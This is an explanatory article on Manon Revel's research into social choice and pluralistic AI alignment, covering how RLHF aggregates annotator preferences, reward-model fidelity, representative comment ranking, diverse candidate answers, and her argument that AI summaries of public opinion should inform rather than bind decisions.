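# Manon Revel on pluralistic and collective alignment of AI systems

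## Manon Revel and the question of whose values an AI system should follow

Manon Revel is an applied mathematician who studies how groups of people make decisions and, since 2023, has also studied how AI systems learn what people want. She calls herself a social choice theorist. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that combine many people's preferences into one collective result. It is relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, because people disagree about values and a company that trains a chatbot must still choose how the chatbot behaves. Revel's work on alignment is largely about how that choice is made and who gets a say in it.

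Revel received her doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 with the thesis *Diversity and Expertise in Representative Governance*. She then spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she led a research programme on AI and democracy. In her profile there, she describes her aim as understanding "how, why, and on what AI models get aligned during fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In September 2024 she joined FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. By November 2025, when the Cooperative AI Foundation hosted a seminar with her, she was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.

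*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) is the closest Revel has come to a personal statement on alignment. In this essay, she and her only co-author, Théophile Pénigaud, argue that AI summaries of public opinion should inform decisions, not make them. Her share in the other relevant works varies. The catalogue ML Anthology lists her first among four authors on SEAL, a study of how well training captures human preferences, and first among five on a paper about ranking online comments. It also lists her among fifteen authors on the Community Alignment dataset, a collection of human preferences, and among fourteen on a framework for democratic control of AI. She is one of eight authors on *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues, and one of 32, outside the core group, on *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025),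 by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The essay with Pénigaud is therefore much better evidence of her own views than a paper with 31 co-authors.

### How human feedback trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the kind of answers that people preferred in comparisons. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her 84-year-old father, who can no longer live alone, should move in with her or go to a care home. The developer has the model write two answers. Answer A is that she should take him in, because families look after their own. Answer B is that he should go to the care home, so that she can keep her job and he can have trained staff around him. An annotator, usually a paid worker, reads both and marks the better one.

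A preference dataset contains many thousands of such choices. The developer uses it to train a second model, the reward model, to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. The annotators' judgement affects this stage only through those scores.

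The usual formula for the reward model sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If 60 annotators out of 100 choose answer A, the best fit is a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. The gap is the same whether all hundred were nearly undecided or they split into two camps with firm and opposite views about family duty. A language model trained hard enough towards the higher score will recommend taking the father in almost every time, and the forty who disagreed will have almost no effect on its advice.

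*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, treats this process as a sequence of design choices, and the care-home case shows how early those choices begin. Somebody picks the annotators, and answer B might well win if they come from a country where most families use care homes. Somebody also decides which answers the annotators see. If the model only produces A and B, nobody can vote for an answer that begins by asking what the father wants.

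Then there is the matter of combining the votes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several ways of doing it and notes that they encode different normative priorities. A random rule would give answer A 60 per cent of the time. A max-min rule, which raises the satisfaction of whoever is worst served, would look for an answer that neither camp finds intolerable. Leaving it to the user would mean asking the woman about her own view of family obligations first. A developer who has never thought about any of this has still picked a rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, make the point about machine learning in general: many systems already implement social choice mechanisms, "often implicitly and without explicit normative scrutiny". (The slogan that social choice should guide alignment is not Revel's; it comes from a 2024 paper by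 Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, *Social Choice for AI Alignment*.)

### Seven voters and two winners

In their 2025 essay, Revel and Pénigaud use a small example to show how much the voting rule can matter when the voters stay the same. Seven voters rank three options from first to last. Four rank them a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a.

Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, option a wins with four votes out of seven. The Borda count uses the whole ranking, giving an option two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third. Option a gets 4 × 2 = 8 points. Option b wins with 9 points, four from the first group, four from the second and one from the last voter. Option c gets 4.

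Both results are defensible. Four voters rank a first and the other three rank it last, while nobody ranks b last. People who think a majority is entitled to its first choice will object strongly to the Borda result, but those who want an outcome everybody can live with will prefer it. They disagree about the purpose of voting, so the ballots can't settle their argument.

The example applies to reward models with very little change. Suppose each of the seven voters compares every pair of options once, as annotators would. Option a beats b by 4 to 3 and c by 4 to 3, and b beats c by 6 to 1. That gives a 8 wins, b 9 and c 4. These totals are the Borda scores, since an option gets one Borda point for each option a voter ranks below it. When all pairs come up equally often, the formula above ranks options by their number of wins. With c fixed at zero, b scores about 1.02 and a about 0.82, so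 training would steer the language model towards b although four of the seven people rank a first. If the developer never collects the comparison between b and c, the same seven people produce a reward model that ranks a highest. Real reward models also generalise across prompts and will not follow this arithmetic so neatly, but the example shows that a developer can change the winner while the voters and their opinions stay the same.

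The essay also raises another difficulty with majority rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If three voters rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Whatever the group picks, a majority would prefer something else. Revel and Pénigaud treat such results as one reason to doubt that a "collective will" exists in a form that any procedure could definitively identify.

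### Counting preferences and changing them

Plurality, Borda and the reward model all aggregate existing preferences without giving people a chance to revise them. Deliberation means forming or revising a judgement by weighing reasons, information and other people's views. Suppose the seven voters talk before they vote, and two of a's four supporters learn something that leads them to rank b first and a second. Option b now has four first choices and 11 Borda points against 6 for a, so plurality and Borda both choose b. But talking can also split a group that had agreed.

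The case for deliberation rests partly on doubts about the preferences that votes and polls record. Revel and Pénigaud argue that preferences depend on the setting in which people are asked for them. A secret ballot protects voters from coercion, while a public one makes them answerable to their neighbours. The two can produce different results, and it is unclear which is the real will of the people. Ordinary opinion polls have the same problem, since many respondents have not yet formed views on the issues. In response, the political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue face to face and the organisers record their views afterwards.

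RLHF as described above sits at the ordinary-poll end of this range, since an annotator only compares two answers and chooses one. Edelman and colleagues object that a preference ordering records what a person chose but not why, so a dispute over free speech and content moderation looks like a difference in taste. In the care-home case, one annotator may choose answer A out of a sense of duty and another because she believes care homes cost too much, but the dataset records both choices identically. News of a generous subsidy could change the second annotator's mind but would not change the first's, so a developer who wants to know what people value would want to distinguish the two reasons.

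Deliberation has drawbacks too. Citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public studies an issue and makes recommendations, can last up to nine months, and Revel and Pénigaud concede that the agreement they reach may be partly due to conformism. People may also still disagree after hearing each other out, so their views still need to be counted. For such cases, Marchal and colleagues, writing about AI systems that supply and shape public knowledge, suggest that groups with incompatible goals should at least agree on procedural requirements, namely that the systems be transparent, accountable to society and open to revision.

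### Elections, lots and delegation

Before she turned to AI, Revel worked on parliaments. On her website, she objects to "the mirage that democracy equals election". Elections treat citizens equally at one moment, when each casts one vote. They do not guarantee that parties filter candidates democratically beforehand, or that representatives deliberate and decide democratically afterwards.

One alternative is to choose representatives by lot, as ancient Athens did for many offices. In *How to Open Representative Democracy to the Future?*, Revel (2023) checks how likely a citizen would be to serve. The political theorist Hélène Landemore had reported a 67 per cent chance of serving at some point in one's life under a Belgian scheme with 29 seats, 76,000 citizens and a new draw every eighteen months. Revel puts the chance below 2.3 per cent, and notes that the higher figure would require a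 new assembly every ten days. She therefore defends selection by lot on the ground that most people can expect someone with their outlook to serve, even though few will serve themselves.

Even that depends on who agrees to take part. Typically only 2 to 5 per cent of the people organisers contact are willing, and they differ from everyone else. Quotas can correct the mix of participants, but they give individuals unequal chances of selection. Annotation has a similar weakness, because the people who agree to compare chatbot answers for pay are not a random sample of the people who will use the chatbot.

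The rival scheme in the 2023 paper is proxy democracy. Citizens either sit in the legislature themselves or nominate someone who does, and each member's vote counts in proportion to the nominations they received. Everyone has continuous influence, and small minorities can at least take part in the debate, but a few charismatic members may accumulate most of the voting power. Revel suggests a possible mixture, a lottery among volunteers in which nominations improve a candidate's odds, and concludes that the choice depends on which principles a society puts first.

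Proxy democracy is related to liquid democracy, which Revel studied for much of her doctorate. In liquid democracy, voters either vote directly or hand their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on again. The mathematics starts from Condorcet's result that, if a question has a correct answer and voters are independently a little more likely than not to get it right, a larger majority is more likely to be right. The result fails when voters know too little. Delegation might help, because people who know nothing about carbon taxes may still know whom to ask. Revel and her co-authors modelled delegation as a random process, identified conditions under which the group probably finds the right answer, and ran experiments with twelve groups that, by her account, matched the theory closely. The danger is again that power becomes concentrated, as it did to an extreme degree in an online liquid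 democracy experiment that her 2023 paper cites.

With Tao Lin and Daniel Halpern, she also asked how many experts a congress needs if it decides by simple majority and can recruit the most competent people in the country. Earlier researchers had conjectured that the ideal number grows more slowly than the population. Revel, Lin and Halpern proved that it should be a fixed fraction of the population, even when the best experts are almost always right. The exception is a society whose average competence falls quickly as it grows, where a single expert can outperform the majority.

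These theorems about finding the truth lend only limited support to any view about alignment, because they assume a correct answer. The question of where an 84-year-old should live has no correct answer against which anyone could grade the voters. The doctorate's final chapter is more transferable. It compares ways of choosing representatives by whether they satisfy five properties: proportionality, diversity, monotonicity, faithfulness and effectiveness. This kind of test doesn't require a correct answer, and Revel used a related property, a guarantee of representation for large enough groups, in her 2025 paper on ranking online comments.

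## Three studies of preference data and representation, 2024 to 2026

### How well a reward model reproduces its own training data

Annotators can shape a chatbot only as far as the reward model's scores agree with their choices. In *SEAL* (2024), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues measured that agreement on a public preference dataset of 160,800 pairs of answers, meant to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. They compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Only the later model had been trained on these pairs, so the comparison shows what the pairs added. Each model has 435 million parameters, which was small even in 2024. The study is now dated, and its figures are no guide to the reward models of late 2026.

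The authors first wanted to know which qualities earn a high score. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, label every text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the targets. The other 17, including eloquence and a positive tone, were "spoiler" features, which a reward model may come to reward by accident. A regression then related the scores to the labels:

r(t) = α + Σ β_f · x_f(t) + ε

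Here r(t) is the score of text t, α is a constant for each pair of answers, x_f(t) is 1 if the text has feature f and 0 otherwise, and ε is the part of the score that the features don't explain. The coefficient β_f is the feature imprint, the number of points that feature f adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier reward model to 2.09 in the later one, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Helpfulness rose from 0.79 to 1.08, while eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore moved the imprints in the intended direction, but eloquence still added about three quarters as much to an answer's score as helpfulness did.

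Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the human rejected. The earlier model agreed with the human on 57 per cent of pairs, little better than chance, and the later one on 74 per cent. The later model's alignment resistance was therefore 26 per cent, even though it had been trained on these pairs. On 8 per cent of all pairs, the earlier model agreed with the human and the later one did not, so training reversed about one in seven of the earlier model's agreements.

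Some of these mismatches may be annotators' mistakes, and others may be real preferences that the reward model failed to learn. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human's choice 86 per cent of the time when both reward models agreed with the human, but only 34 per cent when both disagreed. These percentages can cover only a minority of pairs, because GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers as equal in 73 per cent of them. Separately trained models therefore often disagreed with the same human choices, perhaps because the annotators made mistakes, or perhaps because language models share habits of judgement that some people do not.

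Revel and colleagues attribute much of the problem to ambiguous data. When they read pairs of answers themselves, they often could not tell which was better. In one published pair, a user asks whether he can put bullet holes in a Chinese flag without going to jail. One answer tells him to find another way to express himself, and the other tells him to stop asking about the United States government. Neither answers the question, and a preference between them reveals little about anyone's values.

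Noise is probably a large part of the explanation, but this dataset cannot show how large. It records only one annotator's choice per pair, so researchers cannot check whether a second annotator would have agreed, or distinguish a sincere minority view about when a chatbot should refuse a request from a careless click.

The study's third measure, alignment robustness, is how well the agreement holds when the style changes. Another language model reworded 1 per cent of the pairs while trying to keep their meaning, and agreement with the human choices fell from 74 to 71 per cent. Only changes in tone had a statistically significant effect. When rewording made the chosen answer less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds of a new mismatch rose by roughly a tenth.

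All of these results depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels. When the researchers repeated the labelling on a sample with two smaller models, the labels for harmlessness largely agreed, but those for eloquence and tone were sometimes entirely uncorrelated. The result on harmlessness is therefore better supported than the one on eloquence. The researchers also did not train a chatbot with either reward model, so they could not say how much the 26 per cent would change the answers users see.

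### Bridging and the people it leaves out

Revel's next study, *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is about which few comments a platform should show at the top of an online discussion. It does not train AI models, but it matters for alignment because it tests a guarantee of representation that could apply wherever someone picks a few items on behalf of many people.

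Platforms such as Facebook and X have used bridging, which selects statements approved across groups that otherwise disagree. A simple version scores each comment by its approval in the group that likes it least:

f(i) = min over groups g of (members of g who approve comment i) ÷ (members of g)

A comment scores 0.2 if 70 per cent of left-leaning users and 20 per cent of right-leaning users approve of it. Comments that score well on such measures tend to be less toxic and more informative than those with the most approval overall. But a comment that matters a great deal to one side and doesn't interest the other will score close to zero, however many people support it.

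The paper's main example has six users, three red and three blue, and a platform with room for three comments. One red user and one blue user like the same three comments, each of which scores 1/3. The other two red users share a favourite that no blue user likes, and the other two blue users share one that no red user likes, so both of these comments score zero. Bridging selects the three comments that the same two users like, and the other four users get none that they like. In the paper's basketball version, if the only posts that Celtics and Knicks fans both enjoy are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams, bridging may fill the page with posts about him.

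Justified representation rules this out. When a platform chooses k comments for n users, every group of at least n/k users who all approve the same comment must include someone who approves a chosen comment. In the example, n/k is 6/3 = 2, so the red pair and the blue pair each qualify. The platform must show both of their favourites and has one place left for a bridging comment, so all six users have a comment they like. The platform needs no data on race, religion or party to apply the rule, because the groups come from the approvals and can change with every topic.

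Guaranteeing justified representation can lower the total score. The price of justified representation is the best total score without the guarantee divided by the best total score with it, so a price of 1 means the guarantee doesn't lower the score. In the example, the total falls from 1 to 1/3, so the price is 3. Revel and colleagues prove that, under the minimum-approval rule, the price can be as high as k, the number of comments shown. If the score comes from software that looks only at the text, the price has no upper limit.

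The price is much lower when opinions cluster. Suppose the users fall into c camps, and each camp has at least one comment that all its members approve. The platform can give every user something they like by including one such comment for each camp, which takes at most c places. It then fills the other k − c places with the highest-scoring comments and keeps at least (k − c)/k of the best possible total, so the price is at most k/(k − c). This bound is 1.25 with two camps and ten places, but 3 with two camps and three places, as in the example. Unanimity within a camp is a strong assumption, and the paper also proves a looser bound for camps whose members only roughly agree.

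They then tried the method on comments about campus protests and the right to assemble, collected in 2024 on Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on those of others. The data covered ten questions, most with about 300 American participants, and eight comments were to be selected for each question. They compared three ways of scoring the comments: the number of approvals, the lowest approval among left, centre and right participants, and ratings from Google's Perspective API, software that scores text for qualities such as curiosity and respect.

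| Comments scored by | Participants with no comment they approve | The same, with the guarantee | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Minimum approval (bridging) | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective API | 5% | 2% | 1.12 |

The last row averages the authors' question-by-question results; their main text gives 4 per cent instead of 5, and a price of 1.18.

The guarantee explains only part of these good results. On the question of how administrators had handled the protests, bridging already satisfied justified representation but left 23 per cent of participants without a comment they approved, because too few of them approved the same comment to qualify as a group. The paper's algorithm cut the figure to 2 per cent because it first chooses the comment that the most people approve, then the one approved by the most people still left out. It never needed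 more than two comments to meet the guarantee, which also explains the low prices.

The Perspective API met the guarantee on all ten questions without any help, while bridging did so on five. This is odd because the software does not use votes. One possible reason is that respectful, curious comments appeal to more kinds of people than three political labels can capture. The result could also be an artefact of the data, because participants voted on only a few comments each and Remesh predicted the rest of their votes. If its predictions favour long comments, which the software also tends to rate highly, the two would agree because of length rather than broad appeal. The study re-ranked old comments without showing the new rankings to live users, so the effect on an actual discussion is unknown.

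A French team, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), later used the same Remesh data in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*. They found that rules with a representation guarantee left the fewest people out when the list was very short, around two or three comments. On somewhat longer lists, a rule that spreads its choices across the range of opinion could do better than plain justified representation. Bridging remained the best at finding a comment acceptable to every political group, and no rule was best on every measure. They also identify a weakness in the guarantee, which is that if two very popular comments are enough to satisfy it, the platform can fill the other places however it likes. They prefer a stricter version in which each chosen comment must represent about the same number of people.

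### Candidate answers that differ enough to choose between

When chatbot developers choose which answers to show annotators, they also pick a few items on behalf of many people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026, first released in July 2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how much narrower the models' answers are than people's preferences, and built the Community Alignment dataset in response. Revel was not one of the two lead authors, so the paper is weaker evidence of her own views than the other two studies.

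The study began with a survey of 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for a funny wedding toast to a groom the speaker used to date, and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, the answers varied along one of two scales that political scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy.

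People differed widely within every country, but the countries differed little from one another. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same two scales. In English, nearly all the models' averages fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41 per cent of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales. The other 59 per cent preferred answers that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than the models typically gave.

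That figure may be inaccurate because GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels only 80 to 91 per cent of the time. The main analysis also drops the cases in which someone chose a standard answer from Meta's Llama model, which may make people look less content with ordinary chatbot answers than they were. Still, the gap is large, and errors of that size are unlikely to explain all of it.

Training can go wrong when a developer draws several answers from one of these models and asks people to choose among them. If a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would want an answer that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one. If all four answers offered are secular, religious people will choose the best of those, and the dataset will record agreement. With ordinary sampling, a set of four contained at least one answer expressing traditional values only 15 per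 cent of the time, and at least one expressing survival values 30 per cent of the time. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, since it can change the wording of the answers but leave the values they express the same.

As a simple remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model for four answers at once and telling it that the answers should represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because the presence of one kind of answer makes a second of the same kind less likely. When a user said they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, ordinary sampling from GPT-4o produced four versions of "Of course! What's on your mind?" With the new instruction, one answer suggested giving the task five minutes, and another defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation. The share of sets that covered traditional values rose to 60 per cent, and the share that covered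 survival values rose to 53 per cent.

To test whether this helps training, the researchers built three datasets from the same requests. The first used ordinary answers from one model, the second ordinary answers from 21 models, and the third deliberately varied answers from one model. GPT-4o acted as the annotator and always chose the answer that better fit a given value, such as the more traditional one. The researchers then trained two Llama models on each dataset with several methods and measured how often the trained models beat the originals on that value. With a method that learns directly from the chosen and rejected answers, the smaller Llama's win rate for traditional values was 49 per cent on the first dataset, 56 per cent on the second and 81 per cent on the third. The varied answers gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception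 was steering the smaller Llama towards survival values with examples in its instructions.

This is convincing evidence that uniform answers can prevent training from picking up a preference. It is less convincing evidence that varied answers capture what real people want, since GPT-4o both chose the answers and graded the results. The authors acknowledge that their positive finding is weaker, because they tested it on only two scales.

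Human annotators replaced GPT-4o for the dataset itself. Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66 per cent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a researcher can see whether a choice that would look like an error with only one annotator per prompt is a common minority view. Annotators also explained 44 per cent of their choices in writing, which partly addresses Edelman and colleagues' complaint that a preference ordering leaves out people's reasons.

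The annotators are not representative of their five countries, let alone of humanity. All of them needed some English to follow the instructions. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and in India 69 per cent of the annotators were men. The authors offer a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education. They also say that steering a model towards "any and all preferences" is not the goal. They think developers need to be able to represent different preferences before they can decide which ones to act on, and that personalisation should have limits.

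*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a paper on choosing which people to ask for preferences, cites Community Alignment as showing why diverse candidate answers matter. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) compare Community Alignment with their own test, which they built from the posts and votes of 6,919 Reddit communities. They described a community to 17 models and asked which of about four answers it would prefer. The best model was right only 40 per cent of the time, and the models did worse on small communities than on popular ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned about diverse values and only fail to express them by default, but a model that cannot predict what a small community thinks may also leave out that community's view when asked for four diverse answers.

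## Her 2025 argument that AI summaries of public opinion should inform decisions, not make them

Revel and Pénigaud first circulated their essay as *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, and by June 2025 the Berkman Klein Center was calling it *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*. They argue that language models could help citizens see what they collectively think, but that no government should treat a model's summary as a decision. The abstract has become more cautious over time. In one version they explore AI-based innovations "as discovery tools", while in the version on The Living Library, a governance research website, they explore how far these innovations "might serve" as discovery tools. Both versions contain the same warnings against misuse.

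### From opinion polls to the will matrix

The authors reach their proposal through a history of tools for finding out what a group wants. An ordinary poll collects quick answers to questions the pollster wrote, so the pollster influences the result by choosing what to ask. A deliberative poll collects more considered opinions, but the organisers still set the topic. On Polis, a platform that Colin Megill launched in 2014, participants write short statements of opinion themselves and mark other people's with "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Taiwan used it to gather views on regulating Uber.

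The votes form a will matrix, a table that records how much each person supports each statement. The technique dates back to at least the late 1970s, when Jean-François Steiner asked people to rate 200 to 300 words on a seven-point scale. A statistical method reduced the ratings to a few underlying dimensions, one of which ran from duty to pleasure. Polis treats votes in much the same way. It places people who vote alike near one another, sorts them into clusters, and looks for statements that are popular in every cluster, which is a form of bridging.

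Most of the table of votes is empty because no participant votes on every statement. Remesh, the platform whose data Revel's ranking study used, predicts the missing votes with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 per cent. It then selects statements with support across demographic groups. A language model condenses them, experts review the result, and participants vote on it.

Community Notes, the system that X uses to attach fact-checks to posts, fills the gaps with a formula:

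v = m + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here v is the predicted vote of user u on note n, m is a constant, and i_u is the user's general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The product f_u · f_n is large when the user's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's own helpfulness score. Suppose 80 users in one camp (f_u = 1) give a note an average of 0.9 and 20 in the other (f_u = −1) give it 0.1. With m at 0.3 and i_u at zero, the formula fits these votes with a slant of 0.4 and a helpfulness score of 0.2. A second note that averages 0.6 in both camps has no slant and a helpfulness score of 0.3. It ranks above the first note, although the first has the higher overall average, 0.74 against 0.6.

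Revel and Pénigaud add in a footnote that, as far as they understand the procedure, it produces polarised values of f_u even when the votes themselves are not polarised. If they are right, the software partly creates the division it is meant to bridge.

Two newer systems use language models to write statements that no participant wrote. Generative Social Choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, produces a fixed number of statements to represent a group. With 100 people and five statements, each statement must represent 20 people. The model reads everyone's free-text opinions and writes a statement meant to please the twentieth most satisfied person as much as possible. It then predicts how everyone would rate the statement, sets aside the 20 people predicted to like it most, and repeats the process with the other 80. The method guarantees a version of justified representation,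 but the guarantee depends on how accurate the predicted ratings are.

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, is meant to produce a single statement that a small group can share. Participants write their opinions privately, and a language model drafts candidate statements. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, whereas reward models in RLHF usually don't distinguish between annotators. The Schulze method, a ranked voting rule that near-identical candidates cannot distort, picks the leading statements from the predicted rankings. The participants then rank the top four themselves and criticise the winner, and the machine repeats the process with their criticisms. Its developers found that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and that groups ended less divided than they began. After the round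 of criticism, however, the statements tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight.

The table follows Revel and Pénigaud's own comparison, including their judgement of whether people can follow how each tool reaches its result.

| Tool | What it collects | What it assumes | Can people follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | Quick answers to set questions | The sample resembles the public | Yes |
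| Deliberative poll | Opinions after discussion of a set topic | The same | Yes |
| Polis, Remesh, Community Notes | Short texts and votes on them | Also that a will matrix captures opinion and bridging finds common ground | Yes |
| Generative Social Choice, Habermas Machine | Free text, with some ratings or rankings | Also that a model can predict the will matrix and write for the group | Somewhat |
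| AI Reflector | Free text after prompted reflection | A model can write for the group, perhaps without a will matrix | No |

### The AI Reflector

The authors' own proposal, the AI Reflector, has two steps. First, a person privately writes an answer to an open-ended question, and a language model prompts them to think further. It may ask for reasons, answer factual questions, or offer contrary facts and other people's experiences. Second, a model reads all the revised answers and summarizes where people agree and where their differences can't be reconciled.

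Revel and Pénigaud doubt that a number for each person and statement can represent a debate. Like an annotator's choice in the care-home case, a number leaves out the person's reasons, which a summary could include. They also have a practical reason to try something simpler. In the trial of Generative Social Choice, participants liked statements directly written by a model about as much as those from the full procedure.

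They want the Reflector to meet two criteria. The mirror criterion is that the result should give citizens a better understanding of themselves, so that they can recognise the summary as theirs or reject it. The reflective criterion is that people should have considered their own views in relation to other people's. An ordinary poll can meet only the first. Without the will matrix, nobody can probe the table to find out why a particular sentence appears in the summary. They accept that drawback for a tool that only informs, and they admit that they have no clear technical proposal for the analysis of reasons that would replace the matrix.

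### Why a summary cannot be the collective will

Their central claim is that the collective will has no definite existence apart from the procedures that measure it. They support this with the example of seven voters with two winners, the effect of the setting on stated preferences, and disagreement about what the collective will is. Rousseau used "general will" both for the result of a majority vote under certain conditions and for the decision each citizen would reach after due reflection, and the two can differ. A summary can therefore be reasonable or unreasonable, but there is no true collective will to check it against.

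Revel and Pénigaud call reasonable summaries "self-governance compasses". Citizens can use them to see where they stand, and politicians can use them to see what they have missed, but neither has to follow them. Revel and Pénigaud draw on the political theorist Bernard Manin, who held that representative government depends on a gap between those who govern and those they govern. An official with a supposedly perfect account of what the people want could tell opponents that they were resisting their own will. If everyone knows the account is partial, people can always reply that they want something else.

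Revel and Pénigaud take the division of labour from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In his theory, people discover problems and reasons through informal public discussion in cafés, unions and newspapers, while parliaments and courts turn opinion into law and justify their decisions in public. Revel and Pénigaud place the AI Reflector in the informal part. They write that it should be "bending rather than binding", so it can put pressure on institutions but not make their decisions.

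### The case against binding use

The obvious objection is that voting is imperfect too. Election results also depend on the procedure used, so a government might do better to follow a system that understands the nuances of what people write. The authors raise this objection and compare such a government to Multivac, the computer in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Pointing out that the collective will is indeterminate doesn't answer the objection, since elections have the same problem and still bind everyone. Their case therefore depends on three further reasons.

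One is opaque processing. They hold that political authority requires informed consent, and that everyone must be able to see the rules for transferring power. A voter decides how to mark a ballot, and it counts once, but people whose written answers are summarized by a language model can't tell how much each answer influenced the summary. Asking the model to trace its conclusion back to the original answers would not solve this, because models fabricate explanations to fit the question.

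The lack of equal control and accountability is a separate problem. Nobody can verify that the model gave every contribution the same weight, and nobody can hold it responsible afterwards. Citizens can ask a minister to justify a decision and compare her answer with what she does next year, but a model can produce a plausible justification for almost any decision, including the opposite one. Revel and Pénigaud concede that people also rationalise, but think officials differ from models because principles mean something to officials, who can be held liable for misapplying them.

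The last reason is blind deference. Citizens who believe a system is wiser than they are will find it hard to contest its results, and their consent will become unconditional. The authors regard this as a new form of rule by experts, which would undermine people's sense that their own claims count.

Better methods for inspecting models could weaken the complaint about opacity, and a government could remain answerable for its choice of system, but the danger of deference grows as models improve. The complaint about opacity is also weaker when people vote on the result. If citizens approved an AI-drafted text in a referendum, their votes would make it binding, though the model would still have influenced what was on the ballot.

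Revel presented the argument again at the Cooperative AI Foundation seminar in November 2025, which appears to be her most recent extended public statement of it. In the abstract, she warns against "enabling binding decisions without reflection", making gradual disempowerment seem normal, and "post-rationalising" political outcomes (using a summary to justify a decision already taken). She also asks what such systems "must never replace".

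### What follows for training a model

The essay is about political decisions, so applying it to chatbot training is an inference. Suppose a developer invites the public to write about care for elderly parents, a model summarises the answers as "families should consider home care first", and the developer trains its chatbot to follow that sentence. No official weighs the summary before it affects the advice users receive. This is closer to treating the summary as binding than to using it as a compass. It is also opaque, since neither the summarising nor the training is easy to inspect.

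By the essay's reasoning, people at the company should read the summary, decide for themselves how to respond, publish their reasons and let users challenge them. This reasoning does not justify ignoring public input. Revel and Pénigaud compare an AI summary with an election, but the usual alternative at a company is a decision by its staff. A company also has no equivalent of the parliament that, in Habermas's scheme, receives public opinion and answers for the result. Their argument implies that a developer should not use a summary to avoid responsibility for a decision, but it does not specify who should have the authority to decide instead. Users can also change chatbots more easily than citizens can change countries, so training is only loosely analogous to lawmaking.

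### Reasoned consensus and organised politics

In *AI and Democratic Publics*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object to the whole line of research on AI and deliberation. They think it leaves out power and assumes disinterested individuals who exchange reasons and then go home. In their view, people form their preferences in families, churches, unions and parties, and accept compromises because they expect to deal with one another again.

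One of their examples is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes Islamic centres, churches, rural white residents and childcare workers. When the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, its progressive Christians were furious, while the Muslim coalition and some other members supported the ruling. The coalition held together after difficult talks among leaders who had met regularly for years, and it helped pass a large package of social legislation in 2023. Even an accurate AI summary of members' opinions in 2022 could not have supplied the relationships that kept them together.

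Farrell and Han cite Revel and Pénigaud approvingly for showing how much terms like "collective will" conceal, and are not attacking them. The essay also anticipates part of the criticism. It explicitly declines to claim "that democracy is or should be non-adversarial", and it concedes that citizens' assemblies are much better at creating a group that takes responsibility for its proposals. People who write to an AI Reflector don't form such a group, so nobody defends the summary when a minister ignores it.

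Revel and Pénigaud still disagree with Farrell and Han about having participants write alone. Revel and Pénigaud consider it an advantage because it shields participants from confident speakers and social pressure, while Farrell and Han think it removes the setting in which people learn to compromise. This criticism most weakens the hope, expressed at the end of the essay, that common ground might reappear once people's reasons are free of party identities. It does less to weaken the case against binding use, because that case leaves bargaining to parties and parliaments. The two positions may be compatible in practice, since Farrell and Han think the Habermas Machine might help an organised group find common purpose, and Revel and Pénigaud see more promise in grassroots use than in state consultations.

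### Scale, bias and agents that deliberate for people

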